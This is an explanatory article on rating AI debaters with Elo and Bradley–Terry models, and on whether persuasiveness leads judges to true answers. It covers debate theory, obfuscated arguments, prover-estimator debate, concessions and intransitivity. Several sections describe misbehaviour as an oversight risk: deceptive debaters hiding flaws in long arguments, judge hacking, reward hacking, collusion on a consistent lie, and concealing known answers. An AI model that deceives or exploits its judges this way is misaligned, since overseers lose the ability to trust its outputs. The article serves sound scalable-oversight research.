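# Rating AI persuaders by head-to-head contests, and whether higher ratings lead judges to true answers

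## What does it mean to measure persuasion by who wins, and why might truth win?

A persuasion rating is a number that summarises how often an AI model wins arguments. In each contest, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers fit ratings to the results of many contests, much as chess federations rate players from their games. These ratings measure success at convincing judges, and whether higher-rated models also lead judges to the right answer more often is a separate question. It matters in AI safety because researchers hope to use arguments between AI systems to supervise systems that know more than the people in charge of them.

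In one such contest, described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two large language models (LLMs) a science-fiction story and a question about it. One model had to defend the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. They argued for three rounds, each writing at most 150 words per round, and could quote the story. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text word for word. Then a reader who had never seen the story chose between the answers.

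Suppose two models debate why a pilot in a story leaves her cargo of seed behind when she takes off from a distant moon. One argues, correctly, that she had found the seed to be diseased. The other argues that the ship was too heavy, and quotes the pilot complaining that it will never lift with the sacks aboard. The quotation is genuine, but the first model replies with a passage from two pages later, where the crew has dumped the spare water and the engineer reports that the ship can now carry everything.

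The reader who decides is called the *judge*, and the contest is called a *debate*. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model, the consultant, argues unopposed for an assigned answer, though the judge may ask questions. Khan and colleagues ran each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly half the time.

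The *win rate* is the share of contests in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had the debaters swap sides and averaged the two results. A model that wins 70 of 100 contests, and 50 of the same 100 after the swap, has a win rate of 60%. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the true answer. Win rates can be the same whether judge accuracy is 100% or 0%. If the judge were always right or always wrong, each debater would win once and lose once on every question, so both would have a win rate of 50%.

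In the story contests, the debaters have read a text that the judge has not, which creates an *information gap*. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from gaps in skill and reasoning. In a *reasoning gap*, everyone sees the same question, such as a maths problem, but the debaters are better at working it out. An information gap is easy to arrange because the experimenter only has to withhold a text. But Kenton and colleagues point out that, in the long run, very capable AI systems will probably differ from people in reasoning as well as information. A finding about one gap may not carry over to the other.

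Researchers wanted a measure based on wins because they can count wins without an answer key. Most methods for making models behave as intended depend on human labels, which become unreliable once the model knows more than the labellers. Methods meant to keep working past that point are called *scalable oversight*. Developers can't use judge accuracy to evaluate these methods there, because calculating it requires the missing answers. Khan and colleagues therefore proposed win rates, and the Elo ratings fitted to them, as measures that developers could use to improve supervision without labels. This approach depends on how closely winning is linked to being right. Experimenters can check that link on questions whose answers they already know, but must hope that it holds for other questions.

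### The argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The reason to expect such a link comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In the game, two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, which guarantees that one side defends a false answer.

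The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. In four statements they have reached the issue that decides the choice, without listing everything there is to say about beaches and weather. A debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two strong Go players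 is evidence about which opening move was better.

In a mathematical version of the contest, the judge is a fast algorithm H that can rule only on simple statements. Alone, H answers a question q by computing H(q). If one persuader supplies evidence x, the answer is yes when H(q, x) accepts for some x. If an opponent can reply with y, the answer is yes only when some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for every", which is believed to extend the range of questions that the same judge can settle. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

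Counting primes shows how a debate can expose a false answer. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. A range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number after n rounds, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

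This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy. For real debaters and judges, the claim that truth wins depends on four premises: a false answer has a flaw, the opponent can find it, the opponent can show it in terms the judge can follow, and the judge then sides with the opponent. Each premise can fail, but all four hold in the story of the abandoned seed. The heavy-ship answer conflicts with a later passage, the opponent has read that passage, a short quotation shows the conflict, and a sensible judge changes sides.

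### A false answer has a flaw

Irving and colleagues themselves described a case in which an honest debater may have no specific flaw to point to. Suppose the debate is about how a random process will unfold over many steps. A dishonest debater can choose the chance events so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is wildly improbable. An opponent who examines any single step finds nothing wrong with it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented protocols that can handle random systems, so the problem does not rule out debate in theory.

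A version of this occurs in everyday argument, when each statement is true but the overall impression is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this tactic when they ran debates between people. They responded by letting the honest side challenge the inference, by asking which answer the statements favour when taken together. The premise still holds, since the flaw is now in the inference, but a judge will probably find a bad inference harder to recognise than a false quotation.

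### The opponent can find the flaw

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half of the range contains the error, and he may have to do an astronomical amount of counting to find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras raised this problem with the 2018 theory, in which the honest debater may need exponentially many steps. In their own protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, so they lose the efficiency of following a single path.

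Barnes and Christiano found a problem that was harder to fix, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step is wrong, but neither can tell which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number made by multiplying two very large primes. Standard tests quickly prove that such a number has factors without revealing them. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false. If the debate kept dividing the range this way, an opponent who could always identify a false claim would be able to factor the number. RSA encryption is secure because numbers like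 this one are hard to factor.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that shape, but they could construct less recognisable ones for all the physics questions they were studying. The method is to repeatedly pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the favoured answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, and argue that it supports the answer. The result is hard to tell from a long honest argument, because a judge who checks its steps will find almost every one correct, rather than every one.

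Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by giving the opponent an easier job. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the case for that answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how probable the subclaims are, without having to find the bad one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses points if it did not. Earlier rounds use similar scoring to check whether the estimator's successive probabilities are consistent.

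Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover selects one and argues that 90% is too low. When a judge checks it, the prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The prover's average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average while using comparable computing power.

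An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of flipping, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number. Suppose that two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to show that a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with a hundred indispensable steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

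If an honest prover can find no stable argument, the protocol rejects the true answer. This was Beth Barnes's main objection in her reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. She admired the mathematics but did not think it solved her original examples, because the task was to tell sound long arguments from unsound ones, and rejecting both does not do that. Her objection seems right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their July 2026 revision, which also repaired an error in the main theorem, that the protocol cannot separate true from false arguments when the division into subclaims is unstable. No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

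Irving and colleagues also assumed debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that a weaker one cannot refute. Two copies of the same model meet this condition, but ratings come from contests between different models. When a strong model with the false answer faces a weak model with the true one, their 2018 argument gives no reason to expect truth to win.

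### The judge can follow the demonstration

Suppose two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Irving and colleagues imagined one debater naming the first faulty lemma, and the two then narrowing their dispute to a single inference that the judge could check by logic alone, without knowing what the terms meant. They expected this picture to make readers uneasy, and it should, because much expert reasoning does not reduce to mechanical steps. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts can be justifiably confident of many things without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check in full. Their confidence may rest on long experience or on concepts the layperson lacks.

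This premise looks safer than it is if we only consider an information gap between debaters and judge, because the opponent can show the judge a verified quotation, which is about as plain as a demonstration can be. With a reasoning gap, the opponent has nothing so plain to show, and the judge has to follow the reasoning itself.

### The judge rewards the demonstration

People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call *belief bias*. A debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes may therefore still persuade the judge after a good refutation. Irving and colleagues also needed judges to accept an unfamiliar rule, that one exposed flaw is enough to lose. A judge who hears one moving point and one weak point, and sees only the weak one refuted, may still believe the moving one.

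Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, dropped the requirement that judges vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. This is reasonable, because imperfect debaters sometimes misstate things when defending a true answer. But if lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters never lie under the strict rule, and a more forgiving judge weakens their incentive to be honest.

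More recently, researchers have worried that AI systems will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this *judge hacking*, and cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others in which systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats such exploitation as the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players. Irving and colleagues had also seen this danger, and headed one section of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, but the two could then collude on a consistent lie. They preferred to rely on an opponent with a motive to expose the lie, and suggested reducing bias by using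 several judges, or by training and selecting better ones.

### Does accuracy rise as persuaders improve?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed to judge a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This is the right focus, but it concerns the answer that wins under the best available play, and the 2018 argument by Irving and colleagues also concerns equilibrium. Real models fall short of that. Irving and colleagues said they had no solid argument for honesty when play is merely good, and the theory doesn't determine how judges' accuracy changes as debaters improve from poor to excellent. Consultancy lacks even this theoretical support, because there is no opponent to find flaws or point them out to the judge.

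A model that gets better at arguing usually gets better at defending both true and false answers. Judge accuracy should rise with the debaters' ratings if the improvement helps the true side more, stay flat if it helps both sides equally, and fall if skill does more to disguise flaws than to expose them. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens, and under what conditions.

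## How is a persuasion rating calculated, and where does truth enter it?

The gap between two debaters' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Suppose debaters 1 and 2 have Elo ratings E₁ and E₂. The formula that Khan and colleagues used predicts the share of contests that debater 1 will win:

win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, 10⁰ is 1, and the prediction is 50%. Khan and colleagues rated one version of GPT-4-Turbo at 141, a version of Claude 2.1 at 79 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo at −60. GPT-4-Turbo is 62 points above Claude 2.1, so the exponent is −62/400, or −0.155. Ten to that power is about 0.70, so the prediction is 1/(1 + 0.70), or 59%. GPT-4-Turbo is 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the same steps give 76%.

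The formula is easier to use with odds. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning, and every 120 points roughly doubles the odds. Adding two rating gaps therefore means multiplying their odds. The 62 points between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 give odds of 1.43 to 1, and the 139 points between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo give 2.23 to 1. Their product is 3.18 to 1, which is the same 76% as before.

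The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model in another notation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each competitor has a positive strength γ, and competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). Strengths of 3 and 1 give a probability of three-quarters. Setting γ equal to 10^(E/400), where E is the competitor's Elo rating, gives the Elo formula.

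The prediction depends only on the gap between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change it. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models, adds 1500 to all of them by convention. A rating of 141 can therefore be interpreted only if we know who is rated 0. Dividing the gap by 400, as Khan and colleagues do, is also a convention. Kenton and colleagues divide by 500, so a 100-point lead means a 61% win rate on their scale and 64% on Khan and colleagues' scale. To compare gaps between the two, we first have to reduce those on Kenton and colleagues' scale by a fifth.

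Khan and colleagues describe each player's performance as normally distributed, as in the original chess version of Elo, but their formula uses the slightly different logistic curve. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) notes that people now almost always use Elo in this logistic, Bradley–Terry form.

### Fitting the numbers

Chess players' ratings change after every game. The rule is:

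new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted win rate)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. With K at 20, a debater rated 141 who beats one rated −60 gains only 4.8 points, because the formula gave it a 76% chance of winning. If it loses, it drops 15.2 points. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, explains that this update amounts to stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry model. Each game moves both ratings in the direction that makes its result more probable, and K stays the same as more games are played.

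Updating ratings after each game suits people, whose skill changes over the years, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two debaters both start at 0 and each beats the other once. The winner of the first game rises to 10 and the loser falls to −10. The second game changes the ratings slightly more because the lower-rated debater wins it, so that debater finishes 1.2 points ahead. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change in skill between contests, so this difference is an artefact. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models on questions about scientific literature, avoids it by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once.

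The usual way to calculate the ratings is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed results as probable as possible. For any set of ratings, we add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the actual result of each contest. A computer then searches for the ratings with the highest total. If one debater beats another in three contests out of four, the best fit is a gap of 191 points, which predicts a 75% win rate. With many debaters, no set of ratings will reproduce every win rate, so the fit is a compromise.

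Maximum likelihood gives an unbeaten debater an infinite rating, because raising the rating always makes the debater's record more probable. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite ratings, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite ratings exist if and only if, however we divide the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. When the results don't meet this condition, researchers can add a penalty for extreme ratings, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* does.

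Khan and colleagues also fitted all their results at once, but they minimised the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates, added over all matches. If the ratings predict 50% for a match that came out at 55%, and 92% for a match that came out at 97%, the squared error is the same for both. Maximum likelihood penalises the second miss over four times as heavily, since a 3% rate of upsets is strong evidence against a predicted 8%. Kenton and colleagues switched to a likelihood fit because they found that it worked better with small numbers of games. They had sampled only 512 pairings among five debaters.

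### A tournament step by step

Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters made from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They used *best-of-N* sampling to get a wide range of skill. In this method, a model writes N arguments and a scoring model picks the most convincing. With N = 16, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated −60, while Claude 2.1 was rated 79 with N = 4. In other versions, the debater revised its argument after receiving criticism.

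A match between two debaters covered 291 questions, and they debated each question twice, once on each side. The judge, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, ruled on every debate twice, with the positions of the two answers swapped, because model judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. Khan and colleagues averaged the 1,164 rulings from these 582 debates into a single win rate for the match. They also kept arguments between 70 and 150 words because debaters told to write more had earned higher ratings in a trial tournament, and the researchers could not tell whether those arguments were better or only longer.

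These contests between different debaters are called *cross-play*. Twenty debaters make 190 possible pairs, too many to run at this length. Khan and colleagues instead used a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, where players meet opponents with similar records. They ranked the debaters roughly from earlier trials and paired neighbours in the ranking. Each win earned a point, and each new round paired neighbours in the updated standings who had not yet met. They stopped after four rounds, or 40 matches, one round short of the usual number for 20 players, because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth round was not worth running.

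Matches between closely rated debaters are also more informative. The formula predicts a 98% win rate for a lead of 700 points and 99% for a lead of 900, so it is hard to estimate the size of a large gap from lopsided results. The drawback is that debaters far apart in the table never play each other. None of the three debaters in the opening example played either of the others, so the predictions of 59% and 76% depend on chains of matches against other opponents.

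We can follow these chains using the published win rates. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the GPT-4-Turbo debater rated 141 won 53.5% of the time against a best-of-16 version of Claude 2.1, which in turn won 55.6% against the Claude 2.1 debater rated 79. The odds are 1.15 and 1.25, which multiply to 1.44. That gives the first debater a 59% chance of beating the third, the same as the ratings predict. For the pair with the predicted 76%, one chain of three matches gives 78% and another of four gives 75%. Multiplying odds this way assumes that a single number can describe each debater's skill, which may not be true.

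Khan and colleagues then ran the squared-error fit, with the plain version of Claude 2.1 as the zero reference. They estimated the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which meant repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the results and measuring how much the ratings moved. A narrow interval means that the ratings would probably be similar with another sample of the same kind, but the formula could still be wrong, because all 1,000 fits use the same one. Khan and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system, and got the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.99 or higher, so their ratings depend little on which of the two methods is used.

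With fewer debaters, every pair can meet. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran all six pairings of four models. When the debaters took turns to speak, OpenAI's o3 came first with a rating of 107.6, and the other three scored 6.0, −53.8 and −59.8. These ratings add up to zero, which is another common way to fix the scale. o3's rating can't be compared with the GPT-4-Turbo debater's 141, because the two tournaments have no debater in common.

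### Why not tune debaters for accuracy?

For questions with known answers, Khan and colleagues advise against ignoring ratings and picking the debater that leads to the highest judge accuracy, because a debater can raise that accuracy by arguing badly for false answers.

The extreme case is a debater that concedes. Suppose the judge picks the true answer 70% of the time when two copies of a model debate. The developer then changes the prompt, and the model now concedes in a fifth of the debates where it has the false answer. When two copies of the new version debate, the judge gets all the conceded debates right and 70% of the others, so accuracy rises to 76%. Against the original version, the new one still wins 70% of contests with the true answer, but its win rate with the false answer falls from 30% to 24%. Its overall win rate is 47%, which puts its rating about 21 points below the original's.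 A developer tuning for ratings would reject the new prompt even though it makes the judge more accurate.

Rejecting it is right if the aim is to find out whether debate works, because the extra accuracy comes from the debater revealing the correct answer. The judge has become no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Khan and colleagues point out that a model that always gave up when defending a false answer would produce 100% accuracy, but the method would be useless on unlabelled questions that the model could not answer correctly itself. It would also be useless with a model that could identify the correct answer but concealed it.

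Concessions were a practical problem because developers had trained these models to be honest. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the prompt for consultants, concessions spread to another 3% of questions. They also gave the debater with the false answer separate advice on how to deceive. Accuracy improved, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They eventually gave both sides the same prompt and added a message restating the assigned answer. Using stories also helped, since a long story usually contains something to quote in favour of a plausible wrong answer. On general-knowledge tests, where a false answer is harder to defend, no prompt they tried solved the problem.

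Tuning for ratings has its own weakness, because a debater can gain rating points through anything that sways the judge. This includes padding, which the word limits are meant to curb.

### Separate ratings for true and false answers

The ratings so far are *aggregate ratings*, which cover all of a debater's contests, whichever answer it had. Nothing in their calculation depends on which answer was true. To bring truth in, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to split each debater into two players, one for the contests where it had the true answer and one for those where it had the false answer. The first player's rating is the debater's *correct rating*, C, and the second's is its *incorrect rating*, I. When debater 1 has the true answer and debater 2 the false one, the formula becomes:

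win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400))

The 20 debaters become 40 players, and each of the 40 matches gives two win rates, one for each way of assigning the answers to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues split their five debaters into ten players in the same way. The method also works with other splits. Carro and colleagues used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key, and split each model by whether it was arguing for or against the position it had given when asked beforehand.

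These ratings lead to a prediction about judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in *self-play*, where two copies of the same debater argue against each other. This keeps skill equal on both sides, so the true answer can't win merely because a stronger debater happened to have it. In self-play, a player rated C defends the true answer against a player rated I, and the judge is right whenever the first player wins. Putting C and I from the same debater into the formula gives:

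judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400))

The difference C − I is the debater's *correct-answer advantage*. Predicted judge accuracy is 50% at an advantage of 0, 64% at 100 points, 76% at 200 and 91% at 400. If the advantage is negative, predicted accuracy is below 50%.

This is a prediction about self-play debates, which cross-play does not include, based on cross-play results. Khan and colleagues also ran the self-play debates, on 400 separate questions, so their accuracy figures are measured directly and do not depend on the formula.

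### Why a rating does not determine accuracy

The aggregate rating depends on C and I in a different way. When debaters 1 and 2 meet and then swap answers, the first debate depends on C₁ − I₂ and the second on I₁ − C₂. For evenly matched players, the Elo curve is almost a straight line, so averaging the two win rates is nearly the same as averaging the two gaps:

½[(C₁ − I₂) + (I₁ − C₂)] = (C₁ + I₁)/2 − (C₂ + I₂)/2

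The right-hand side is the mean of debater 1's two ratings minus the mean of debater 2's. So the aggregate rating roughly follows the mean of the correct and incorrect ratings, while judge accuracy in self-play follows the difference between them. Knowing the mean of two numbers does not tell us their difference, and the reverse is also true. Four imaginary debaters illustrate this:

| Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Mean | Advantage | Predicted judge accuracy |
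|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 76% |

Suppose a developer starts with the debater rated 200 when defending true answers and 0 when defending false ones, and trains it until both ratings are 200. Its win rate against an opponent rated 0 on both sides rises from 63% to 76%. Judge accuracy in self-play falls from 76% to chance, which a developer who tracked only wins would miss.

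If training raises the correct rating by c points and the incorrect rating by i points, the aggregate rating rises by about half of c + i, and the advantage changes by c − i. When accuracy rises with ratings in an experiment, c was larger than i for those debaters, with that judge and those questions. A concession problem lowers the incorrect rating, so accuracy rises while the aggregate rating falls.

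The approximation gets worse as the advantage of arguing for the true answer grows. Suppose one debater is rated 500 when arguing for the true answer and 100 when arguing for the false one, and another is rated 400 and 0. The first is 100 points better on both sides. But the judge almost always sides with the truth, so when the debaters swap answers, each usually wins with the true answer and loses with the false one. The better debater wins only 55% of the time overall, which is a gap of 34 points in aggregate rating. If the judge were always right, every debater would have the same aggregate rating. A narrow spread of aggregate ratings can therefore mean that the debaters are about equally skilled, or that the judge usually finds the true answer whoever is arguing.

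### Why it takes three debaters

A debater's advantage compares two players who never meet in cross-play, because a debater does not face itself there. Their ratings have to be linked through other opponents, and with only two debaters there is no link. The player defending the truth for debater 1 meets only the player defending falsehoods for debater 2, and the other two players meet only each other. Adding 100 points to both players in the first pair would not change any predicted result, but it would raise debater 1's advantage by 100 and lower debater 2's by 100. The matches therefore determine the sum of the two advantages but not how it is split between the debaters. Fang and colleagues describe the general requirement that comparisons must connect all the competitors for a single ranking to be possible.

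A third debater supplies the connection. Write d₁₂ for the rating gap C₁ − I₂, which we get from debater 1's win rate with the true answer against debater 2, and use the same notation for the other pairs. Then:

C₁ − I₁ = d₁₂ − d₃₂ + d₃₁

Suppose debater 1, defending the truth, beats debater 2 in 70% of contests, a gap of about 150 rating points. Debater 3, also defending the truth, beats debater 2 in 57% of contests (a gap of 50) and debater 1 in 64% (a gap of 100). When debater 1 defends the truth against a copy of itself, its advantage is therefore 150 − 50 + 100 = 200 points, so the judge is predicted to choose the true answer in 76% of those contests.

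This sum assumes that ratings add, so that a lead over one opponent carries over to every other, and also to self-play, where the two sides may share the same blind spots. Three debaters allow a partial test, because the same advantage can also be calculated from the other three win rates, as d₁₃ − d₂₃ + d₂₁. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the ratings do not add, and the predicted accuracy is unreliable.

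## What must be true of the contests for a single rating to make sense?

Elo ratings use one number per debater to predict the result of every pairing, including those nobody has run. This works only if the results are transitive and rating gaps add up. Each debater's skill must also stay the same across topics and sides, and the results must be independent.

### Transitivity and additivity

Suppose A beats B in 70% of contests, and B beats C in 70%. *Weak transitivity* requires only that A beat C more than half the time. *Strong transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates, so at least 70%. The Elo formula is stricter still. The rating gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the odds must multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by 7 to 3 are 49 to 9, so A must beat C in about 84% of contests.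 If A beats C in 75%, the results are strongly transitive, but no set of Elo ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that ratings can reproduce every win rate if and only if, for any three players, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. In rating points, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, because the loop ends at the player where it began.

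### The same skill on every topic and side

Khan and colleagues call one debater more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of their contests, provided that debaters perform equally well across all questions. If a debater's performance varies by question, the ranking depends on the mix of questions. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time on history questions and 30% of the time on physics questions. With equal numbers of each, A wins 60% overall. With three physics questions for every history question, A wins 45%, so B ranks higher.

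A single rating can also fail when a debater's strength depends on which side it argues, even if separate correct and incorrect ratings fit the results perfectly. Suppose debater 1 has a rating of 100 on both sides and debater 2 has a rating of 0 on both. Debater 3 often concedes when it has the false answer, so its correct rating is 300 and its incorrect rating is −500. Averaged over both sides, debater 1 beats debater 2 in 64% of contests, and debater 2 beats debater 3 in 55%. If one rating per debater fit these results, debater 1 would beat debater 3 in 68% of contests. It wins only 60%, which is less than its 64% against debater 2, so even strong transitivity fails.

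However, sides alone can't produce a cycle. Debater 1 wins more than half its contests against debater 3 when C₁ − I₃ is greater than C₃ − I₁, which is the same as C₁ + I₁ being greater than C₃ + I₃. The debater with the higher total therefore always wins more than half the contests, which makes the order consistent despite the inconsistent gaps between debaters.

### Independent results

Each match in the tournament by Khan and colleagues had 1,164 rulings, four on each of 291 questions. If all the rulings were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the four rulings on a question always favoured the same debater, the match would have only 291 independent results, and the standard error would be 2.9 points. The true standard error is probably between these two values. Researchers can estimate it by resampling whole questions instead of single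 rulings.

Human judges add another kind of dependence because they remember earlier contests. Khan and colleagues never gave a human judge two questions about the same story. They also chose each consultant's answer at random rather than guaranteeing each judge an equal number of true and false ones. With that guarantee, a judge who had agreed with the first several consultants would have had a reason to disagree with the rest.

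### A cycle of three debaters

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of contests. This could happen if A relies on quotations, B argues fluently with few quotations, and C is good at exposing quotations taken out of context. A would usually beat B because it has more evidence, B would usually beat C because it gives C little to attack, and C would usually beat A by attacking its evidence.

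Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood fit makes each player's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. A wins 70% against B and 30% against C, which totals 100%, and the other two debaters have the same total. Equal ratings predict 50% in every contest, which gives that total too, so all three debaters get the same rating. Every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and running more contests won't correct the error. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so the gaps around the loop add up to about 440 instead of zero.

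The ratings also change if we add copies of a debater. Suppose a second copy of B enters the tournament, giving A two opponents it usually beats. The new ratings are 35 for A, 0 for both copies of B and −35 for C. They predict that A will beat C in 60% of contests, but C wins 70%. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies can inflate ratings in this way. Extra copies do no harm if rating gaps add, but the risk matters for AI debaters because researchers often enter many versions of the same model. The tournament by Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters, including seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo and seven of Claude 2.1.

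### How consistent judges can produce a cycle

A cycle doesn't require inconsistent judges. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be cyclic even when every voter has a consistent order of preference. Suppose three judges differ in whom they find persuasive:

| Judge | Most persuasive | Second | Least persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
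| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 pick A over B, judges 1 and 2 pick B over C, and judges 2 and 3 pick C over A. If the panel decides by majority vote, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If a randomly chosen judge decides each contest, each of these win rates is 67%, close to the 70% in the cycle above.

A cycle can also occur with one judge and three topics, if A is best on the first topic, B on the second and C on the third, in the orders shown in the table. It can even occur on one topic, if a judge compares debaters on evidence, logic and clarity and picks whoever is better on two of the three. Choosing more consistent judges would not remove any of these cycles.

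### Separating rankings from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They convert each win rate into log-odds, which are rating gaps on a different scale. A player's rating is the average of its log-odds against all players, counting zero for itself. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part.

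Suppose A leads B by 200 points, B leads C by 200, and A leads C by 100. A's average lead, counting 0 against itself, is (0 + 200 + 100)/3, or 100. The same calculation gives 0 for B and −100 for C. Used as ratings, these averages predict that A leads B by 100, B leads C by 100, and A leads C by 200. The actual leads differ from these predictions by an extra 100 points for A against B, B against C, and C against A, which is a pure cycle. The winners alone don't reveal the cycle, because A beats both of the others and B beats C. But the ratings predict that A will beat C in 76% of contests, when the true figure is 64%.

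*Multidimensional Elo*, also proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, adds a term for the cyclic part. In its simplest form, each player has a rating r and two more numbers, a and b:

log-odds that player 1 beats player 2 = r₁ − r₂ + (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂)

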